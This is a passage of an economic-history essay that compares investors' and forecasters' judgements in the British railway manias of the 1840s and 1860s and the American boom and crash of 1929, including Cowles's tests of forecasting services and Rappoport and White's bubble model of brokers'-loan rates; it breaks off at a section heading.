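Promoters said the new lines would pay because they would be cheaper to build, at about £20,000 a mile. At that cost, a 10% dividend needed revenue of about £3,300 a mile. Promoters promised an average of only £2,000, enough for a 6% dividend after running costs. Many investors seem to have hoped for £3,000, enough for 9%. The companies' own plans therefore contained disappointing forecasts, but investors thought these too conservative, partly because of a popular belief that traffic on the earlier railways had beaten every expectation.

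The new lines took in roughly £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, cost 50 to 100% more to build than promised, and spent about half of their revenue on running costs instead of 40%. Their return was therefore between 1.25% and 2.5%. The return for the whole industry was a little higher because the older lines were still doing well. In 1850 the industry took in £2,080 a mile, and half of that, £1,040, was profit, a return of 3% on the cost of the lines. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) gives independent figures that lead to the same result. In 1850 railways paid about 5% on £90 million of loans and preference shares (whose owners receive a fixed dividend before other shareholders are paid) and an average of 1.83% on £150 million of ordinary shares, or 3% on the combined £240 million.

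The East Anglian Railway is an extreme case. Its promoters planned to build 87 miles for £764,400 and expected revenue of £93,074 a year and a profit of 7.7%. By the end of 1848 it had built 68 miles for £1,247,382. Its revenue in 1855 was £46,694, less than 4% of that cost, before operating expenses.

The shortfall arose partly because forecasters counted the same passengers more than once. Traffic takers estimated each line's revenue as if no other line would serve its district. The promoters of a line to Harrogate expected it to earn £20,000 a year, but it earned £10,557 because two other lines also ran there by then. The line also cost four times the estimate.

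Odlyzko concludes that dishonest accounts hid the railways' poor returns for a while but did not cause them, though many people at the time blamed fraud. In early 1849 investigators showed that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Arthur Smith, a pamphleteer, had claimed in 1848 that railways made no profits and paid every dividend out of money raised from investors. If he had been right, dividends would have stopped when the new money did, but they only shrank in the early 1850s.

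Odlyzko thinks that by mid-1846 investors had enough information to be certain that average returns would be poor. His main argument starts from a well-known book by the statistician G. R. Porter, which used records of the tax on stage-coaches' licensed capacity to estimate that coach passengers in England travelled about 358 million miles in 1834. The traffic takers' method, which had worked in the 1830s, assumed that railways would double this. At two old pence a mile (240 to the pound), passengers would bring in about £6 million a year. Goods would bring in about £3 million if the ratio of goods to passenger revenue stayed the same as in 1845. A network covering most of the main roads could therefore expect about £9 million a year. The traffic takers' separate forecasts added up to £24 million, and a 10% return required £30 million to £60 million.

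But British railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, 60% more than the supposed maximum of £9 million, and they did so on about 7,000 miles of track rather than the 12,000 in the calculation. Odlyzko acknowledges the problem and explains it by economic growth, which the method left out. He argues that the absurd gap between £9 million and £24 million should still have made investors look harder. That is reasonable, but a careful reader in 1846 could have correctly replied that the method was too pessimistic. The simpler comparison of revenue with construction cost is stronger evidence, because it needs no forecast of how far people will travel. It shows that investors needed something no large group of railways had yet achieved, though it couldn't prove that railways would never achieve it.

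### Experienced investors who still lost

Odlyzko calls the boom a collective hallucination. Campbell and Turner studied lists of subscribers to new railways that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Women and clergymen, often portrayed as naive investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital. Merchants supplied 30.7%, and gentlemen, officers and nobles 34.3%. The richest 1% of subscribers provided nearly a third of the money. About a quarter of all Members of Parliament subscribed. Of the 12,549 people on the 1846 list, 3,248 had also subscribed the year before, and these repeat investors supplied 46.6% of the capital in the two lists.

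Businesspeople, and people who lived near the railway they invested in, tended to choose projects with higher returns. Railway directors and promoters did no better than other experienced investors, which counts against the idea that insiders created the boom to cheat the public.

The 1846 subscription list includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it leaves out small investors at the height of the excitement. The lists also record only who first agreed to buy shares. Campbell and Turner admit that subscribers could have sold to others, though subscribers stayed liable for all the company's debts until Parliament passed its Act, which may have discouraged them from selling before then. The finding that experienced people promised most of the money is sound, but it is less clear whether they still held the shares in 1849.

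Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, found that investors correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends and built them into share prices, but could not predict changes further ahead. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested another possible justification for the market's prices. The theory is that shares in a new technology fall when the technology becomes so widespread that its risks affect the whole economy, and investors demand a higher return for holding the shares. Campbell and Turner found little evidence for it.

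Odlyzko and Campbell disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that investors misjudged what railways would earn several years ahead. Campbell sees this as short-sightedness in otherwise sensible people, while Odlyzko calls it irrational because a little arithmetic would have corrected it. The evidence that short-term pricing was sensible also helps explain the disaster. Dividends on established lines kept rising until the middle of 1847, so an investor who compared prices with current dividends would have been reassured for two years after the peak. Experience did not help either, because the 1830s had taught investors to hold on to their shares. Many observers blamed falling prices on the pressure of instalments and expected shares to recover as soon as construction stopped.

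Share prices started falling long before dividends, which suggests that some investors anticipated the decline better than Odlyzko allows. Between 1847 and 1849 Robert Lucas Nash published detailed analyses of individual companies' accounts and identified the problems that later brought the companies down, but share prices did not reflect these problems until the end of 1849.

### Whether the press fed the boom

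The railway press had a financial incentive to encourage speculation because it depended on advertisements for new companies. In the autumn of 1845 there were more than two dozen railway papers, two of them daily, and most closed when the advertising dried up at the end of the year. Their reputation was poor, and a lawsuit in 1846 showed that even the most respected of them sold favorable coverage. John Robertson, who edited the Railway Record and had promised readers integrity and independence, sued a promoter for twelve and a half pounds owed for a flattering article about the promoter's own railway. Robertson had printed the article as if his staff had written it, and his clerk's testimony implied that this was routine.

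Some general newspapers were as enthusiastic without being paid for each article. The Morning Herald, a London daily, celebrated the sums investors were subscribing, and the Daily News declared in its first issue that what was good for the railways was good for the empire. But investors had plenty of evidence that they should distrust the press. Nobody has shown how much investment these articles attracted. The papers multiplied because the boom brought them advertisements, so at least part of the influence ran from the boom to the press.

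Contemporaries soon credited the critics with ending the mania. In October 1845 the Law Times said that The Times had checked it, and three months later the magazine Titan gave joint credit to The Times and the Bank of England's rate rise. The dates only weakly support this. The Times had been campaigning for about three months before prices began to fall, and it printed its table of the 1,428 schemes on 17 November, after most of the speculation had died down. It had also tried mockery, in a verse of 2 September warning that so many stags, or people who applied for shares to sell them at once, "may terminate in a stag-nation" (reprinted in Property Chronicle's *Media and the British Railway Mania of the 1840s*, 2019).

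The critics may have saved some people from losing deposits on schemes that never got beyond a prospectus. Walter Bagehot, Wilson's son-in-law, reported that Wilson believed he had saved several men's fortunes. The critics may also have made the mania worse for a while. In 1845 a rumour spread that the government would stop registering new railways, as some critics wanted, which gave anyone with a promising scheme a reason to hurry.

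The critics' effect on construction is even harder to estimate. One report calculated that railways would have spent about £64 million in 1847, rather than £44 million, if they had found it easy to raise money. Two years of gloomy articles may have caused some of the difficulty, but high interest rates and a financial panic would have made raising money hard anyway. Odlyzko treats any saving due to the critics as speculation. He is more confident that they chose a weak argument, because they appealed to altruism by telling people to stop investing for the good of the economy, when they could have appealed to self-interest by telling them that they would lose their money.

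### The 1860s

After the 1840s, British investors largely avoided ordinary railway shares, but towns without a good service still wanted railways. Between 1860 and 1870 the network grew from about 10,000 miles to about 15,000. *Bagehot's giant bubble failure* (Odlyzko, 2023) puts the cost at about 20% of a year's national output, compared with about 30% for the boom of the 1840s. Shareholders again did badly. This time the boom ended in a sudden panic in May 1866, which almost nobody fully foresaw.

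The lesson investors took from the 1840s contributed to the problem, because it led them to take on more risk in the 1860s than they knew. They had seen ordinary shareholders lose money while owners of railway bonds and preference shares were paid steadily, with almost no defaults, so they came to regard bonds and preference shares as safe. Both had been safe because Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow. A company raising £300,000 from shareholders could normally borrow no more than £100,000. In the 1860s promoters found ways round the limit. The best known was the Lloyd's bond, named after the lawyer who devised it. Building contractors used such instruments to finance lines that few people would buy shares in.

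Bagehot, who became editor of The Economist in 1861, was better prepared than most because he believed that bubbles happened often and that an observer could identify some in advance. He tried to judge the new boom by Wilson's method of comparing planned investment with the nation's savings. In December 1863 he estimated those savings at about twice the figure he had cited the year before, and concluded that the new companies were too small to threaten the economy. But he had left out railways, where spending had already jumped in 1862 and would reach about £30 million a year, three times its usual level. Official figures were available, and The Economist itself published many of the statistics he needed. Even with them, he would have been using a method that was right in the 1840s for the wrong reason, because it measured whether the country could afford the railways, not whether they would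 be profitable.

William Newmarch, an eminent statistician, wrote The Economist's yearly reviews of business, which began in 1864. His view of the 1840s was more hopeful than the shareholders' experience justified. In 1857 he wrote that the traffic takers, for all their extravagance, "were unable to imagine a rate of progress so rapid" as the one that followed. By then many lines were earning more than the traffic takers had forecast, but the forecasts had been for the early 1850s, the lines had cost far more than planned, and ordinary shares were paying about 3%. Anyone who remembered the forecasts of the 1840s as too low was unlikely to be suspicious of the next ones. Odlyzko judges that hardly any prominent observer of the 1860s did much better than Bagehot. He makes a partial exception for Marmaduke Sampson, the financial editor of The Times, who warned more forcefully but relied mostly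 on personal judgement.

Interest rates gave a signal. The Bank of England's rate reached 9% twice in 1864, higher than in the panic of 1847. Bagehot was alarmed that year but relaxed when the disasters he feared did not happen. A common explanation was that business had entered a new era of high profits and could afford higher interest rates.

In the 1840s, the losses fell on thousands of individual shareholders over four years and never put an important financial institution in doubt. In the 1860s, finance companies that disclosed little in their accounts held much of the risk. The largest was Overend, Gurney, which controlled perhaps half the London trade in discounting bills (buying short-term business debts for slightly less than their face value). When it sold shares to the public in July 1865, Bagehot was the most sceptical journalist to write about it, but he put his doubts politely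 and did not repeat them. The company was already hopelessly insolvent, yet its shares traded above the price investors had paid until the middle of April 1866. It closed on 10 May.

Like railway investors in the 1840s, Overend, Gurney's shareholders learned that they could be made to pay more on partly paid shares. They had paid £15 on shares with a face value of £50, and the company had said in its prospectus that it did not intend to ask for more. They had to pay about £25 more on each share and eventually got about £8 back. Bagehot had recommended partly paid shares in 1862 because the unpaid part protected a company's creditors. Railway shares crashed again in 1867, when investors found out how much the larger railways had been hiding.

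## Forecasters in the 1920s boom in radio, electricity and shares

The critics of Britain's railway booms were mostly editors, politicians and pamphleteers, but by the 1920s Americans could buy predictions from specialists. The Yale economist Irving Fisher counted nearly eighty forecasting agencies in 1925, according to Novel Investor's *Fortune Tellers*, a set of notes on a history of the trade. Many agencies published every week or month, so economists could later score whole groups of them, including those now forgotten.

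The Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large American companies, rose sixfold in eight years and peaked at 381 on 3 September 1929, as Latson (2014) recounts. Bierman, a finance professor at Cornell, puts it at 199 on 13 November, when the autumn crash ended. The index recovered to 294 in April 1930 and then fell to 41 on 8 July 1932, 89% below the peak.

### Radio and electric power

General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919, mainly to send messages overseas. David Sarnoff, RCA's commercial manager, saw a bigger business in home receivers. In 1920 he forecast that the company could sell a million sets at $75 each within three years, for a total of $75 million. RCA's sales from 1922 to 1924, its first three years of selling sets to the public, came to about $83 million. The census found radios in 40% of American homes in 1930 and in more than 80% in 1940.

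RCA's shares rose much faster than its sales. According to Novel Investor's *New Levels in the Stock Market by Charles Amos Dice*, they traded at $49 in May 1927 and rose from $85.25 to $420 during 1928. RCA had never paid a dividend on them. The shares collapsed after 1929, but the number of radios in use kept growing.

Demand for electric power and the price of utility shares also diverged. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930. Demand fell in the Depression, but by 1935 the country was generating more power than in 1929. The Dow Jones index of utility shares fell from about 145 in September 1929 to about 17 in July 1932, and was lower still ten years later.

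Much of the difference came from how investors had financed the industry. Holding companies bought control of local power companies with borrowed money, and other holding companies then bought control of them. Suppose a power company costs $100 million, earns $8 million a year and has raised half its money from bonds that pay 5%. Its shareholders earn $5.5 million on $50 million, or 11%. A holding company buys all the shares and borrows half the price at 5%, so its own shareholders earn $4.25 million on $25 million, or 17%. If a second holding company buys the first in the same way, its shareholders earn about $3.6 million on $12.5 million, or 29%. But if the power company's earnings fall by 45%, the shareholders at the top earn almost nothing. Samuel Insull's group, based in Chicago, was one of the largest of these pyramids, and it collapsed in April 1932.

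Bierman argues that utility shares set off the crash. They were vulnerable to bad news about regulation, and when it came in October 1929 their prices fell. People who had bought them with borrowed money then had to sell, and the selling spread to other shares.

Forecasters who said that radio and electricity would transform American life were right. Charles Dice, a professor of business, also argued in a book published in August 1929 that the new level of share prices reflected real economic changes. Many of those changes were real, but share prices peaked a month later.

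### What the main forecasters said, and when

The table compares the Dow on or near the day of each call with three later levels. The figures are rounded, and those for Roger Babson's first two warnings are approximate because only the time of year is known.

| Call | Date | Dow | Further rise to the peak | Change to the low of November 1929 | Change to the low of July 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
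| Babson warns | September 1927 | 195 | 95% | +2% | −79% |
| Babson warns | September 1928 | 240 | 59% | −17% | −83% |
| Federal Reserve Board warns | February 1929 | 305 | 25% | −35% | −86% |
| Paul Warburg warns | March 1929 | 310 | 23% | −36% | −87% |
| Harvard Economic Service warns | April 1929 | 310 | 23% | −36% | −87% |
| Babson warns | 5 September 1929 | 370 | 3% | −46% | −89% |
| Fisher reassures | 15 October 1929 | 347 | none | −43% | −88% |
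| William Peter Hamilton warns | 25 October 1929 | 301 | none | −34% | −86% |
| Harvard Economic Service reassures | 2 November 1929 | 273 | none | −27% | −85% |

Every warning looks excellent when measured against the 1932 low in share prices. The low of November 1929 is a harder test because it shows the gain from the crash alone. A reader who sold in 1927 on Babson's warning could not have bought back for less even in the worst week of the crash. That warning became profitable only because of the Depression, and hardly anyone who warned about shares had predicted a depression on that scale.

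### Babson's three Septembers

Roger Babson ran a statistical service near Boston that sold business forecasts by subscription. On 5 September 1929 he told his annual business conference that a crash was coming and "may be terrific". The Dow lost about ten points that day, a fall journalists called the Babson Break. TIME's *The Crash* notes that prices then recovered. The historian Walter Friedman writes in Financial History (2026) that the October collapse made Babson a celebrity.

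In the speech, which Fisher quoted in *The Stock Market Crash—and After* (1930), Babson said he was repeating a warning he had given at the same time in each of the two previous years. He predicted that the crash would take 60 to 80 points off the Dow. From its level on 5 September, that would have left the index between 290 and 310, well above where it stood when he first gave the warning. The Dow actually fell 182 points from its peak by mid-November and 340 by 1932.

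Babson never named a date. If each warning is given two years to come true, his September 1927 warning narrowly failed, because the market peaked just as the two years ended. His 1928 and 1929 warnings were correct. Investors who stayed out of the market from 1927 missed large gains before the peak. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the market rose almost 50% in 1928.

Babson predicted the severity of the downturn better than most. Thomas (2024), in *Babson's Warning*, quotes him as expecting "a serious business depression" in which people would rush to sell their shares, and The Market for Ideas' *Babson's Early Warning* adds that he spoke of factory closures and unemployment. But he didn't foresee how long it would last. In a surviving film, he announced that business had turned the corner and that 1931 should offer the greatest opportunities in a generation. A follower who sold in September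 1927 and bought back at the start of 1931, when the Dow was at about 165, would have paid about 15% less than he had sold for, then lost three-quarters of his money by July 1932.

### Warburg and the Federal Reserve Board

Paul Warburg, a New York banker who had helped design the Federal Reserve, has the best record of the major forecasters. On 9 March 1929 the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle* printed his warning that if unrestrained speculation spread too far, the collapse would hurt the speculators and also bring on "a general depression involving the entire country". Klein (2001), in *The Stock Market Crash of 1929*, quotes another passage, in which Warburg compared investors to people who think flying is only going up and forget that a pilot also has to land.

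The market peaked six months after Warburg spoke, and in November 1929 it was more than a third below its level on the day of his warning. He was also right about the severity, although his forecast applied only if nobody restrained the speculation, and he did not estimate how deep the depression would be.

A month earlier, in February 1929, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington publicly warned banks against using Federal Reserve credit to finance speculation. Lenders were already charging unusually high rates on loans to buyers of shares. The Board was trying to change what banks did, and it gave no date or size for a fall in prices, so its statement can be scored only loosely. On 14 February the Federal Reserve Bank of New York voted to raise its lending rate from 5% to 6%, and the Board overruled it. Klein reports that the Board rejected nine more attempts before agreeing to the increase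 on 9 August. The Dow rose another 13% over the next 25 days.

Alexander Dana Noyes, the financial editor of the New York Times, also criticized the boom throughout 1928 and 1929, as Klein confirmed by reading the paper for those years. Fisher's book lists several people who thought in the autumn of 1929 that the market had peaked. One of them, Emerson Wirt Axe, wrote in a business weekly on 18 October that no sustained advance was likely. In *Lessons for 2017 from a Man Who 'Called' the Crash of 1929*, Zweig describes a calculation by the Karsten Statistical Laboratory of New Haven that shares were up to 25% too expensive by early 1929. If the laboratory was right, the fair value of the Dow was roughly 250, and the index fell well below that in the crash.

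### Fisher's plateau

Fisher, the most eminent economist in the United States, made a forecast that was unusually easy to test. In mid-October 1929 he said that stock prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". In the fuller version given in Economic Prism's *Holding the Permanently High Plateau*, he doubted that prices would soon, if ever, fall 50 or 60 points and expected the market to be "a good deal higher within a few months". The Dow fell more than 60 points before the end of the month.

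Economic Prism dates the remark to 17 October, but Price, in *The Past of Forecasting*, dates it to 15 October. Klein pointed out that the usual source, a satirical collection of 1931, gave no reference for it. However, the New York Times had reported the speech at the time, and Latson links to its account.

Fisher had reasons for his optimism. He argued, correctly according to Dimand (2019), that changes in the value of money made government bonds riskier than investors thought, which could justify higher share prices relative to bonds. On 5 September, the day of Babson's speech, he also argued that investment trusts, companies that hold many different shares, had made shares safer to own (reprinted in Novel Investor's *Oh Yeah?*). He invested his own fortune in the market, and Dimand repeats a joke that he lost eleven million dollars there after making ten million.

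Some later economists have partly agreed with him about share values. Sirkin, in *The Stock Market of 1929 Revisited*, applied a formula for valuing growing companies and concluded that it was misleading to call the period a "speculative orgy". Even if 1929 prices were reasonable given what people knew, the forecast that they would be higher in a few months was wrong.

Fisher's forecast for shares went wrong because it depended on his forecast for business. In his column of 28 October he wrote that only a severe business slump could cause a serious decline in shares, and that a slump seemed unlikely. In his 1930 book he conceded that the September peak had been too high. He maintained that the new plateau in share prices had survived the panic and was justified, but shares had fallen below it by 1932.

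### How the services did as a group

Garfield Cox, an economist at the University of Chicago, scored six forecasting services on how well they predicted general business activity, not share prices, over the 1920s. He published his results in 1929 and a revised edition in 1930. According to Fels (1968), in *The 1920s*, Cox took a short quotation from each service for every month. Near each major turning point, he marked a forecast right if it pointed towards the coming change, wrong if it predicted a change the other way, and neutral if the service was silent or expected business to go on as before.

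Across the eight business peaks and troughs from 1919 to 1929, 33% of the services' forecasts were right six months before the turn, and 79% were right three months after it. The services did rather better at troughs than at peaks.

The early figures also overstate the services' accuracy, because Cox began scoring each turning point only in the first month when at least one service got it right. For the peaks alone, 25% of the scored forecasts were right six months ahead, but Fels calculates that this would drop to 13% if the months Cox left out counted as failures. Services also got full credit for predicting the direction of a change even if they expected it to be trivial, so a forecaster who expected a small dip in 1929 would have scored as well as one who expected a disaster. On Cox's separate scale of general correctness, the services' scores for 1929 vary a lot from month to month.

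In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, Alfred Cowles (1932) tested 45 agencies that either picked individual shares or predicted the whole market. Sixteen financial services made about 7,500 recommendations of individual shares, which did 1.43% a year worse than the average share. For 24 publications that predicted the whole market, Cowles calculated what an investor would have earned by following each publication's advice from January 1928 to June 1932, a period that includes the end of the boom and nearly all of the fall.

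As a group, the 24 forecasters did 4% a year worse than the average of all random performances. Cowles also made up 24 imaginary forecasters who changed their advice at random times, to see what luck alone would produce. The best of the real forecasters did no better than the best of the imaginary ones, and the worst did worse than the worst of the imaginary ones. One reason, quoted in The Irrelevant Investor, is that the publications made sixteen bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones in 1931, when the market fell 54%.

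That period was short and extreme, so Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, followed 11 of the 24 for longer, seven of them until July 1943. Forecasters often worded their advice so loosely that they could later claim to have meant something else, so he had two readers grade each forecast independently. He then imagined an investor who put all his money in shares after a wholly bullish forecast, half after a doubtful one and none after a wholly bearish one. He compared each result with that of an investor who always kept half of his money in shares.

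The 11 forecasters beat that investor by an average of 0.2% a year. They made 4,712 bullish forecasts, 1,107 doubtful ones and 1,085 bearish ones, although bear markets occupied 98 months of the period and bull markets only 88. Their average view was right in every bull market and wrong in every bear market. Cowles suggested that forecasters were bullish because readers prefer good news and a gloomy forecaster might not stay in business. He also thought that history had misled them, because since 1871 shares had never gone more than about ten years without a new high.

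Among forecasters this bullish, a persistent pessimist such as Babson was bound to stand out after a crash.

### Hamilton's record

William Peter Hamilton, the editor of the Wall Street Journal's editorial page, used the Dow theory, which is based on the writings of Charles Dow, the paper's first editor. Its followers look for changes of trend in the averages of industrial and railway shares. Hamilton's editorial "A Turn in the Tide" appeared on 25 October 1929, the day after the first great day of panic. He had not predicted the peak seven weeks earlier, but he recognized that the trend had changed. A reader who sold on his advice avoided a further loss of a third in three weeks.

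Cowles also tested Hamilton's forecasts from 1904 to 1929, and Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* summarizes the result. Hamilton announced 90 changes in the market's direction and was right about 45 of them. Following him would have earned 12% a year, while holding the shares in the Dow would have earned 15.5%. At those rates, a dollar would have grown over the 26 years to about $19 by following Hamilton and about $42 by holding the Dow shares.

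The period Cowles studied ended in December 1929, with the Dow at about 248, so Hamilton's last call received credit for only a small part of the decline that followed it. Cowles also took no account of risk, which was lower when Hamilton told readers to stay out of the market and hold cash. Robert Rhea, another follower of the Dow theory, objected to this in 1933, according to *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (Dimand and Veloce, 2010).

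In 1998 Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Alok Kumar re-examined Hamilton's 255 editorials from 1902 to 1929. LeCompte, in *Classic Research*, reports that they judged him right about the market's short-term direction about 60% of the time. Their figure differs from Cowles's partly because Cowles counted only changes of position. They also found that Hamilton beat the market on the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for risk by dividing an investor's return above the interest on cash by how much that return varies. Hamilton was more accurate in bear markets than in bull markets, which counts against the explanation that he reached 60% by being mostly bullish when prices rise more often than they fall.

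Both results can be true, because an investor who followed Hamilton would have made less money by 1929 but faced less risk of large losses.

Cowles later found a forecasting agency he could not dismiss. It had the best results since 1928 and a record going back to 1903. Following it for 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year, compared with 10.9% from holding the Dow. Cowles did not name the agency, but he wrote that three men had run it in turn, each a declared disciple of his predecessors, and that they tried to recognize when a trend had already turned rather than predict the turn. This description sounds very much like Hamilton's school.

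Cowles thought the method might work because share prices had momentum. In monthly data from 1836 to 1935, a rise followed a rise, or a fall followed a fall, in 62.5% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Dimand and Veloce note that Cowles and another economist, Holbrook Working, showed in 1960 that part of this apparent momentum came from using monthly average prices. Averaging smooths a series, so the monthly averages of a price that moved at random would repeat their direction about 58% of the time.

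### Why so few forecasters saw the Depression

Noyes had warned about shares for two years, but he wrote in his memoirs that even in October 1929 nobody had predicted the "crushing severity" of what followed. American industrial production fell by more than half between July 1929 and July 1932.

The Harvard Economic Service, which economists at the university had set up to sell forecasts to businesses, nearly made a good forecast. In its letter of 20 April 1929, it expected some recession and thought that "a protracted liquidation" of shares might follow. In May it said that signs of recession were increasing. Industrial production peaked in July, but share prices rose again over the summer, and the service became less worried. On 2 November, after the crash, it told subscribers that the recession was not the start of a depression. In December it forecast recovery by spring, and in June 1931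 it was still announcing that recovery had begun. Fisher was even more hopeful. In May 1930 he wrote that the slump was to the depression of 1920–21 as a thunder shower is to a tornado.

Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, asked whether these forecasters should have known better. They begin with a story that the economist James Tobin heard as a student. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at Harvard noticed that the service's charts pointed to a sharp downturn. W. L. Crum, an economist there, saw nothing in business conditions to explain it and feared that a gloomy forecast might cause harm, so he left the downturn out of the forecast.

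Harvard's charts showed three curves. Curve A measured speculation, using share prices and payments between New York banks. Curve B measured business, using commodity prices and bank payments outside New York, and curve C measured the interest rate on short-term company loans. Harvard believed that A led B by six to twelve months. It had found this pattern by searching data from 1904 to 1913, so the excellent fit in those years did not test the method. Fisher relied on his own weekly indexes of commodity prices and of the fifty most heavily traded shares.

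Fair and colleagues fed these series into modern statistical models that predict each month from the previous ones. Each forecast used only data from before its starting date and projected industrial production two years ahead. The table shows three of the starting dates, with percentage changes calculated from the levels they report.

| Last month of data | Forecast from past production only | Forecast from Harvard's curves | Forecast from Fisher's indexes | What happened |
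|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1929 | −5% | −15% | +22% | −30% |
| September 1929 | −6% | +18% | +24% | −37% |
| December 1929 | −7% | +8% | +9% | −34% |

The Harvard curves did give a pessimistic forecast in the summer of 1929, which lends Tobin's story some support. But the pessimism came from a 10% drop in curve A between March and June that other share indexes do not show, and the forecast was no longer pessimistic by the autumn. Even after the crash, forecasts based on both sets of data were for growth.

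The simplest model, which uses past production only, shows why. The equation fitted to data up to June 1929 is

log IP = 0.0374 + 1.399 × log IP one month earlier − 0.413 × log IP two months earlier,

where IP is industrial production. The last two coefficients add up to 0.986, very close to one. This means that the model treats a fall in output as almost permanent but not as the start of a long decline. If production falls by 1% in one month, the model expects it to fall by about another 0.4% in the next month and 0.2% in the month after, and then to settle. After each bad month, it therefore concluded that the worst was nearly over, much as Harvard and Fisher did.

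Fair and colleagues conclude that neither the start of the Depression nor its length was predictable from the data of the 1920s, and that both forecasters' views were justified, though wrong. They reached this conclusion even though they used a production index and statistical methods that were not available in 1929. Their evidence is good for the series they tested, but the models were fitted to about ten years of data with only one deep slump, which ended quickly. The models also left out bank failures and the debts of holding companies. Warburg, who was thinking about credit and used no equations, reached a better answer.

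The study also tests only the most likely outcome, while the forecasters made claims about less likely ones too. Price quotes the Harvard service as saying after the crash that a serious and prolonged depression like that of 1920–21 was "out of the question". A rough calculation from the simplest equation and its published margin of error gives a typical error of about 16% for a forecast two years ahead. From December 1929, that implies about one chance in six that production would be at least a fifth lower two years later. The data gave Harvard a reason to expect a mild recession, but not to rule out a depression.

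## What lenders' rates and other market prices showed in 1929

People who lent money to share buyers, or paid for the right to trade on the floor of the stock exchange, could lose their own money, so the prices they agreed to are evidence of what they expected. A forecaster who was wrong about 1929 might lose subscribers. Lenders seem to have feared a crash well before it came, and stockbrokers may have too. But none of these prices showed when the crash would come, and some became informative only when economists analysed them sixty years later. Having money at stake also did not guarantee good judgement. Fisher had his own fortune in the market, and the people who bought from those who sold in time were risking money too.

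### Buying on margin

Many investors in the 1920s bought shares with borrowed money, as Rappoport and White (1991) describe in *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* In the mid-1920s a customer might pay 20 to 25% of the price in cash, called the margin, and borrow the rest from a stockbroker, who kept the shares as security. If the price fell far enough to use up the margin, the broker asked for more cash (a margin call) and could sell the shares if the customer didn't pay. Brokers borrowed much of the money they lent from banks or at a desk on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, using their customers' shares as security again. These brokers' loans grew from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion on 1 October 1929.

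Lenders normally charged about the same rate on brokers' loans as on other safe short-term loans. In 1928 and 1929 they charged much more, and by late 1929 the gap was 3.6 percentage points wider than usual.

A lender who fears a crash has reason to charge a premium. Suppose a bank that could earn 6% a year elsewhere lends $50 for three months against a share worth $100. The share can lose half its value before the bank is in danger. But suppose the bank sees a 4% chance that the share will fall to $40 and the borrower will default, in which case it would lose $10 and its interest. To earn as much on average as it could elsewhere, it must charge about 9.6% a year, a premium of 3.6 percentage points. A 2% chance of a fall to about $29 would justify the same premium, so we cannot tell from the premium alone how likely the lender thinks a crash is or how large it would be.

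Lenders and brokers protected themselves in other ways. The evidence is fragmentary, but margins seem to have risen from about 25% to 40 or 50%, which should have made the loans safer and reduced the premium. Lenders also moved away from fixed-term loans, which made up 21 to 32% of brokers' loans in 1926 and 1927 but less than 10% after mid-1928. By then nearly all the lending was in call loans, which the lender could demand back on any day. The monthly variability of share prices, however, hardly changed until the month of the crash. Rappoport and White concluded that lenders were worried about a collapse.

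### Turning the premium into odds

Their model splits the price of a share into a value that future dividends justify and a bubble. The bubble grows at a steady rate until it bursts, and then it disappears. While the bubble is smaller than the margin, a collapse would still leave the shares worth more than the loan, so the lender charges the normal rate. Once the bubble is larger than the margin, the lender adds a premium that grows with it. Leaving out one small term, the rate is

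c = [ρ − φ × (m − b) / (1 − m)] / (1 − φ),

where c is the rate on the loan, ρ is the return the lender normally requires, m is the margin and b is the bubble, both as fractions of the share price, and φ is the chance that the bubble bursts during the loan and the borrower then fails to pay. With a margin of 0.5, a bubble of 0.6 and φ at 0.04, the formula gives the 9.6% in the example above.

Rappoport and White fitted the model to the rates on 90-day loans from 1920 to 1934. In their quarterly data, the bubble began to affect rates at the end of 1927 and grew by 22% a quarter. At the end of September 1929, when the Dow stood at 343, they put the bubble at 188 points, or 177 using monthly data, which was about half the market's value. By mid-November the Dow had fallen 42% from its September level, so the estimate from lenders' rates was roughly the right size for the autumn crash but far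 too small for the full fall to 1932.

The quarterly estimate of φ was 2.5%. This figure combines the chance of a collapse with the chance that a margin call would then fail, and the two cannot be estimated separately from the data. The table, calculated from the estimates of φ, shows how much the chance of a collapse depends on the assumed chance that a margin call would fail.

| Share of margin calls that lenders expected to fail | Chance of collapse per quarter, from quarterly data | Chance of collapse per quarter, from monthly data |
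|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 13% | 7% |

Rappoport and White thought it hard to defend a failure rate above 5%, because most margin calls succeeded even during the crash. Only 0.16% of the exchange's members went bankrupt in 1929, a smaller share than in an average year. If the failure rate was at most 5%, the chance of a collapse was at least 25 to 50% in every quarter. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with how long the boom lasted. At 50% a quarter, a boom has less than a 1% chance of lasting another seven quarters, as this one did after the end of 1927. At 25%, it has a 13% chance. The calculation assumes that lenders cared only about average returns. If they wanted extra pay for taking risks, the true chance of a collapse was lower.

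Rappoport and White's model could not have predicted when the crash would come, because it assumes that a collapse is equally likely in every period. It also relies on data from after the crash and on an assumed path for margins. In a later paper they treated each loan as an option, because a borrower who can walk away from a loan in effect has the right to sell the shares to the lender for the amount owed. According to *Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929* (White 2006), this method also implied, well before October 1929, that a crash of 25 to 50% was possible.

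Anyone in 1929 could see the premium, because rates on brokers' loans were among the most closely watched figures in the money markets. But it appeared too early, at the end of 1927, nearly two years before the peak. The Dow was then close to its November 1929 low, so selling at that point paid off only because of the Depression, as did selling on Babson's first warning.

White found that from 1920 to mid-1928, a higher premium on call loans tended to precede lower share returns the next month, but his equation explained only about a tenth of the variation in returns. After mid-1928, the market rose for more than a year while the premium stayed high.

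### Objections to the bubble reading

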